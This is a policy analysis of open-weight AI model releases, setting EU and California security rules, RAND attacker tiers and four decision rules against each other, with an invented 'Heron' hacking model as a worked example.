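Neither the European Union nor California requires a developer that guards a model against theft to also refuse to publish it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter promise adequate protection against theft for models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. They must specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

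This security commitment lasts until the developer makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them. Ending it at publication is sensible, and RAND too sees no value in securing copies of a public model. But on its own, the commitment would let a developer end its duty to guard a dangerous model by publishing it. The Code prevents this through its rules on accepting risk, which require signatories to judge a model's systemic risks acceptable before they release it.

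The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. This exemption resembles the allowance in Google DeepMind's policy for models that add nothing to what is publicly available, but it applies to every company that signs the Code.

The exemption works badly if "capabilities" means general ability. A model might be worse than the best open model at most tasks and still contain much more knowledge of dangerous biology, perhaps because the open model's developer filtered its training data. An attacker who wanted that knowledge would then have good reason to steal the weaker model. Regulators can avoid this problem by comparing the models separately on each dangerous capability.

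Even on that reading, one company's release can lower the security that the Code requires of others. If open models keep overtaking closed ones only a few months old, the commitment could lapse for a leading model within months of its launch, even if nobody has judged the open release safe.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires less. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not set a security level or specify a tier of attacker. This provision no longer covers the weights once a developer has released them.

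The word "unreleased" could be confusing, because a company may release a model to customers while keeping its weights. The word most naturally describes the weights, so a model available only through an API would still be covered. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both the Californian law and the European Code, also uses the word. It lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed access logs among the protections for unreleased weights.

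SB 53 requires developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer that described a model as too dangerous to lose and then published it would need to explain the inconsistency. But the law does not ban publishing such a model, and its security provision leaves the release decision to the developer.

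## How would a release decision be made tier by tier?

European and Californian law leave developers to judge whether a model is safe enough to publish. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, official bodies recognise that holding back the most capable open models is one of the strongest safeguards available, but governments have no clear process for deciding when to step in and use it.

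A developer that wanted to take attacker tiers into account could follow one of four rules:

- Weakest-tier rule: refuse to publish if the weakest tier could do unacceptable harm.
- Lower-threshold rule: publish only below a capability threshold that is stricter than the one for closed models.
- Marginal-risk rule: publish if the model adds little to what existing open models offer.
- Total-harm rule: add up the expected harm from all the tiers and publish if the benefits outweigh it.

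### Which tier decides the matter

A developer planning its security identifies the strongest thief it has to stop. If that is a criminal syndicate, the developer needs SL3. It doesn't have to examine OC1 and OC2 separately, because SL3 keeps out those weaker attackers too.

There is no such shortcut for publication, which admits everyone. Let Hₖ be the harm that tier k would do with the weights, and let L be the most harm the developer will accept from any tier. Publishing passes this test only if:

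Hₖ ≤ L for every k from 1 to 5

The tier with the largest Hₖ decides the result, and it can be any of the five. For a model that can explain how to make biological weapons, it is probably one of the lowest tiers, because those attackers are numerous and lack the expertise the model supplies. For a model that automates AI research, it is probably OC5. For a hacking model, it may be the criminal groups in between.

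The strongest recipients also matter because they can get the most out of the weights, and any version they publish reaches amateurs too. A developer therefore has to measure what the strongest recipient could turn the model into, then assess what the weakest could do with that version.

### Refusing because of the weakest tier

The weakest-tier rule suits dangers where a single successful attack would be catastrophic. To apply it, a developer needs a limit on acceptable harm and an estimate of what someone with little skill or money could do with an unrestricted version of the model. The developer doesn't need to count attackers or put a value on the benefits of release.

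The rule can be too lenient, because a model that is useless to amateurs would pass even if it let a mid-ranking state build a weapons programme. It can also be too strict, because it would block a model that helps amateurs even if they could already download the same help elsewhere.

The developer also has to decide how likely harm must be to count as "could," because some amateur could do serious harm with almost any capable tool. Trials with novices are too small to measure rare successes. If one novice in a thousand could succeed with a model's help, a trial that gave the model to 75 novices would have a 93% chance of recording no successes (0.999⁷⁵).

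### Setting a lower threshold for open weights

Tse and colleagues give the fullest account of the lower-threshold rule in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai. They build on an earlier framework for frontier models in general and take from it the terms "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings that call for stronger safety measures). They cover misuse and accidents but leave out loss of control over AI, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

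They judge a model on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment (E) is the setting in which people run the model, including the laws and oversight that apply there.
- Threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as an attacker, a careless user or a fault in the model.
- Enabling capability (C) is what the model can do without additional safeguards. The abilities that matter most are bottlenecks, meaning those that determine whether a harmful outcome is possible at all.
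- Societal resilience (R) is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because companies that make DNA to order check what their customers ask for.

A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Publication raises E because people can run the model in places with no oversight, and T because more kinds of attacker can change it. It also raises C because the developer has to count every ability that a well-resourced actor could extract, while a closed model's developer has to count only what the product does with its safeguards in place.

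Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgment and give no formula, but a simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose risk is E × T × C and society can absorb R = 60 units. A closed model with E = 1 and T = 2 reaches that limit at C = 30. If publication raises E to 2 and T to 3, the model reaches the limit at C = 10. If defenders then use open models to raise R to 90, it reaches the new limit at C = 15.

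A model that is too dangerous to publish this year can therefore be acceptable next year, or already be acceptable in another country. Because downloads cross borders, a cautious developer would have to base the decision on the least resilient society that attackers might target.

The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the model's safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights with documentation and watch for reports of problems. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take further measures, and the developer restricts or stages access. In the red zone, the model has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

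If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only the wider ecosystem can respond. Hosting sites could take down copies, for example, but Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules.

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. The developer of a closed model can manage a yellow-zone risk with identity checks, filters and oversight of how customers use the model. Publication removes those controls and leaves mainly the safety training, which attackers can undo cheaply. The framework therefore implies that a yellow-zone model has to become green before its weights are published, either because the developer has built in more durable protection or because society's defenses have improved enough.

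Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's two-week staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice, but they don't assign the model to a zone. To count as green when its weights were released, the model had to be broadly acceptable even without its refusals. That is hard to reconcile with what outside testers found, although Z.ai could reply that rival models already posed much of the risk. An outsider can't settle the question, because Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower but don't say how much lower.

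### Testing the version an attacker would use

All four rules depend on knowing what an attacker can do with the weights, and developers rarely have good evidence of this. In their RAND paper, Paskov and colleagues describe four approaches to evaluation, which they call "proportional evaluation" and number PE1 to PE4. Only one of the 37 model families they reviewed fulfilled all four.

A family that fulfilled none may still be harmless, because the finding is about the quality of the testing. The review also ends in April 2026, before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show how developers tested the open models that have since caused the most concern.

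Even a conscientious developer will still have doubts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which cites the RAND paper, notes that a worst-case assessment has to examine the model after malicious fine-tuning, but that few developers do this and nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Each test is also expensive because it involves retraining the model.

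Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in a model's training data, its training methods, the tools it can use or the way it is released. GLM-5.3 shows why, since its new hacking ability came entirely from further training.

### Publishing a model that adds little

The American company Thinking Machines used a version of the marginal-risk rule in 2026 for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal evaluations, trials by four outside organisations, and a study in which the company retrained the models to comply with harmful requests. The retrained versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk.

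To use this rule, a developer needs up-to-date measurements of the best open models and a fair comparison with its own. OpenAI gave such comparisons more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it would have few ways to intervene after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared OpenAI's maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with three Chinese open models that had not been fine-tuned this way. That comparison favours caution because it may overstate the danger gpt-oss added, since the same fine-tuning might have made the Chinese models more dangerous too.

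Comparing an open model with a closed one is riskier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. A developer that compared only the models' abilities would conclude that GLM-5.2 added nothing, although it offered attackers help that Claude withheld.

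Models with similar scores can also differ in who can use them. Thinking Machines says that finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use.

The rule's deeper problem is that it can allow a release even when the existing level of risk is unacceptable. Once one developer has published a dangerous model, every other developer may publish an equally dangerous one. The result can also change overnight. A developer whose model matched Kimi K3.1 Pro would have failed the test the day before Moonshot released those weights and passed it the day after.

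Tse and colleagues use marginal risk more cautiously, to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One that equals them should get standardised tests, and one well below them needs only lighter measures. This works less well when the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. If closed models improve quickly, a model can fall well below them and still be capable enough to help someone make a weapon. The framework would have to rely on its red lines to catch such a model.

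### Adding up harm and benefit

The total-harm rule takes in more than the others. Let nₖ be the number of attackers in tier k who would misuse the model, and let xₖ be the extra harm that each would do on average, compared with what they would do without it. Let B be the benefits, including attacks that defenders prevent with the model. The developer publishes if:

n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + n₃x₃ + n₄x₄ + n₅x₅ < B

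Each xₖ depends on the earlier estimates of what access the release adds, whether attackers can run the model, and whether its help leads to harm. NTIA wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how an attacker's technical expertise changes the marginal risk, and researchers still have few measurements for individual tiers.

Rare catastrophes can make the sum almost meaningless. Suppose 1,000 amateurs each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a million units of harm. The expected harm is 1,000 units. If the chance is instead one in a hundred million, the expected harm is 10 units. The release decision may depend on which estimate is right, but no trial could distinguish between them.

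Under such uncertainty, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Those measures include banks blocking suspicious payments and suppliers controlling dangerous materials. The essay warns that without this default, users will have to rent capable AI from a handful of companies.

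The essay claimed in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but GLM-5.3 has made that claim outdated for hacking. The essay's argument about evidence doesn't depend on that claim, but it conflicts with the fact that nobody can undo a release. Delaying a model that proves safe, by contrast, loses the public only some months of benefit. For a model that might cause mass deaths, weak evidence is therefore a better reason to wait than to publish. The essay's default is easier to defend for a model whose worst likely use is more fraud.

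### Options between closed and open

A developer has options other than a closed model and a public download. The tiers below follow from RAND's definitions, and each entry assumes that the developer's own servers remain secure against every thief its security level can stop.

| Option | Tiers that can use the model | Tiers that can hold the weights | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
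| API with safeguards | All five, within the safeguards | Only successful thieves | Accounts, faulty versions, the whole service |
| Hosted fine-tuning | All five, with more scope for misuse | Only successful thieves | Accounts and customers' modified versions |
| Vetted access | Approved users, plus insiders (OC3) and states (OC4, OC5) that get past the checks | Only successful thieves | Each user's access |
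| Controlled download | Approved users at first, all five after a public leak | The same | Future approvals, but no copies |
| Staged release | Depends on the stage, all five at the end | Only successful thieves until the last stage, then all five | Everything until the last stage, then nothing |
| Open-weight release | All five | All five | Nothing |

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train a model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, concedes that fine-tuning access allows more misuse than an ordinary API, but the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off.

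The company generally advises developers to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, and its stages need not end in publication. It does not say what evidence should justify the next stage or how to measure whether defenders are ready, which are the hardest parts of the decision. There is also no standard length for a stage. NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so Z.ai's two weeks were at the very short end.

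Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose turning these options into a tiered system in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates its safety. National AI safety institutes would lead work on risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as biomedical databases such as UK Biobank admit only trusted users. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", without direct access to the weights.

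Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of openness, "leaving most of the world without access to them". Better ways to trace copies might later allow more releases.

Their proposal fits the evidence better than a single yes-or-no test, but the comparison with medical databases is weak because a leaked medical record mainly harms the people it describes, while one leaked copy of a model's weights can reach attackers in every tier. The sandbox is safer for the most dangerous models because researchers never hold a copy. Applying the database principle to AI "would require careful new design", according to a summary of the proposal in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

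*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts access by purpose instead. Models for learning would be deliberately limited in ability and open to anyone. Users of research and development models would have to provide more identification as the models became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, whose weights would never be public. Toh and Jain want independent bodies to assign the levels, so that developers don't judge their own releases.

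Attackers can lie about their purpose, which Toh and Jain partly allow for. They also rate a model's capability, its autonomy and the stakes of the field where people use it, and they go by the highest rating. So calling a frontier hacking model educational would not make it downloadable.

### One invented model under four rules

Suppose a developer has built Heron, a hacking model that runs on a good home computer. After the developer retrains it to be as dangerous as possible, Heron scores 62 out of 100 on a test of dangerous ability. The best existing open model scores 60 but needs rented server chips. The developer's threshold is 70 for closed models and 55 for open ones. The developer will accept at most 20 units of harm from any one amateur, and an amateur could do at most 5 units with Heron.

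If the developer publishes at once, it expects this much extra harm in the first year:

| Tier | Attackers who would misuse Heron | Extra harm from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 50 |
| OC2 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |
| OC3 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| OC4 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| OC5 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 110 |

It also gives estimates for the other options. Staged release here means offering the model only through an API for six months and then publishing the weights. Defenders' fixes are assumed to prevent 60% of the harm that the open weights would otherwise do.

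| Option | Extra harm | Benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| API with safeguards | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| Vetted access | 2 | 25 | +23 |
| Controlled download | 10 | 35 | +25 |
| Staged release | 32 | 75 | +43 |
| Open-weight release at once | 110 | 90 | −20 |

Under the weakest-tier rule, the developer publishes at once, because no amateur could do more than 5 units of harm. Under the marginal-risk rule, it also publishes at once, because Heron scores only two points above a model that anyone can download. Under the lower-threshold rule, it offers Heron through an API but keeps the weights, because 62 is below 70 but above 55. Under the total-harm rule, it chooses staged release.

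Both rules that favour immediate publication leave out the combined harm done by amateurs. Heron puts an existing level of ability on thousands of home computers. Each amateur does little harm, but together they do 50 units, which would break the weakest-tier limit if it applied to the whole tier. The marginal-risk comparison leaves out this harm because the test score doesn't reflect what it takes to run the model. The lower-threshold rule avoids the mistake partly by luck, because a developer going by the score alone would reach the same verdict even if Heron needed a data centre.

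Staged release beats the API only if the fixes prevent at least 55% of the harm, so a small error in the assumed 60% could reverse the choice. If the fixes prevent 10%, the net benefit of staged release falls to 15.5 units and the API is clearly better. Open-source maintainers had patched only about a tenth of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them under Project Glasswing, so a developer would need a good reason to assume 60%.

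Now suppose Heron can also help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the existing open model can too. The developer would not publish Heron under the weakest-tier rule but would still publish it under the marginal-risk rule. Under the total-harm rule, the decision would depend on a guess about a very rare event.

### What the tiers leave out

RAND's scale gives every published model the same rating, so a developer can't use it alone to decide which models to publish. The verdicts in the example differed because of information that the scale doesn't contain.

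The most obvious omission from a count of attackers is the benefits of release. Someone who counted only attackers would never publish a model, because the best possible result would be no harm. Tse and colleagues group the benefits under outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. AI Frontiers counts more than 160,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, which suggests how much people build on open weights but doesn't measure the value of what they build.

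The scale also ranks attackers by capability without including motive, which is missing from the six attributes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* too. Yet motive can matter more than resources. A criminal syndicate has far more money than a lone extremist, but it wants to make more, so it has much more use for a hacking model than for a pathogen. A state that could make a pandemic virus has to fear infecting its own people. A developer that assumed every capable attacker was willing would overstate the danger of higher-tier attackers using a biology model and might overlook the few people in the lowest tier who would use it.

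Finally, the scale doesn't count the attackers in each tier. Suppose only half as many OC1 and OC2 attackers wanted to misuse Heron. The extra harm from publishing it at once would fall from 110 units to 65, which is less than the benefit of 90. Immediate publication would then do more good than harm, even though Heron's abilities, the attackers' tiers and the developer's security hadn't changed.
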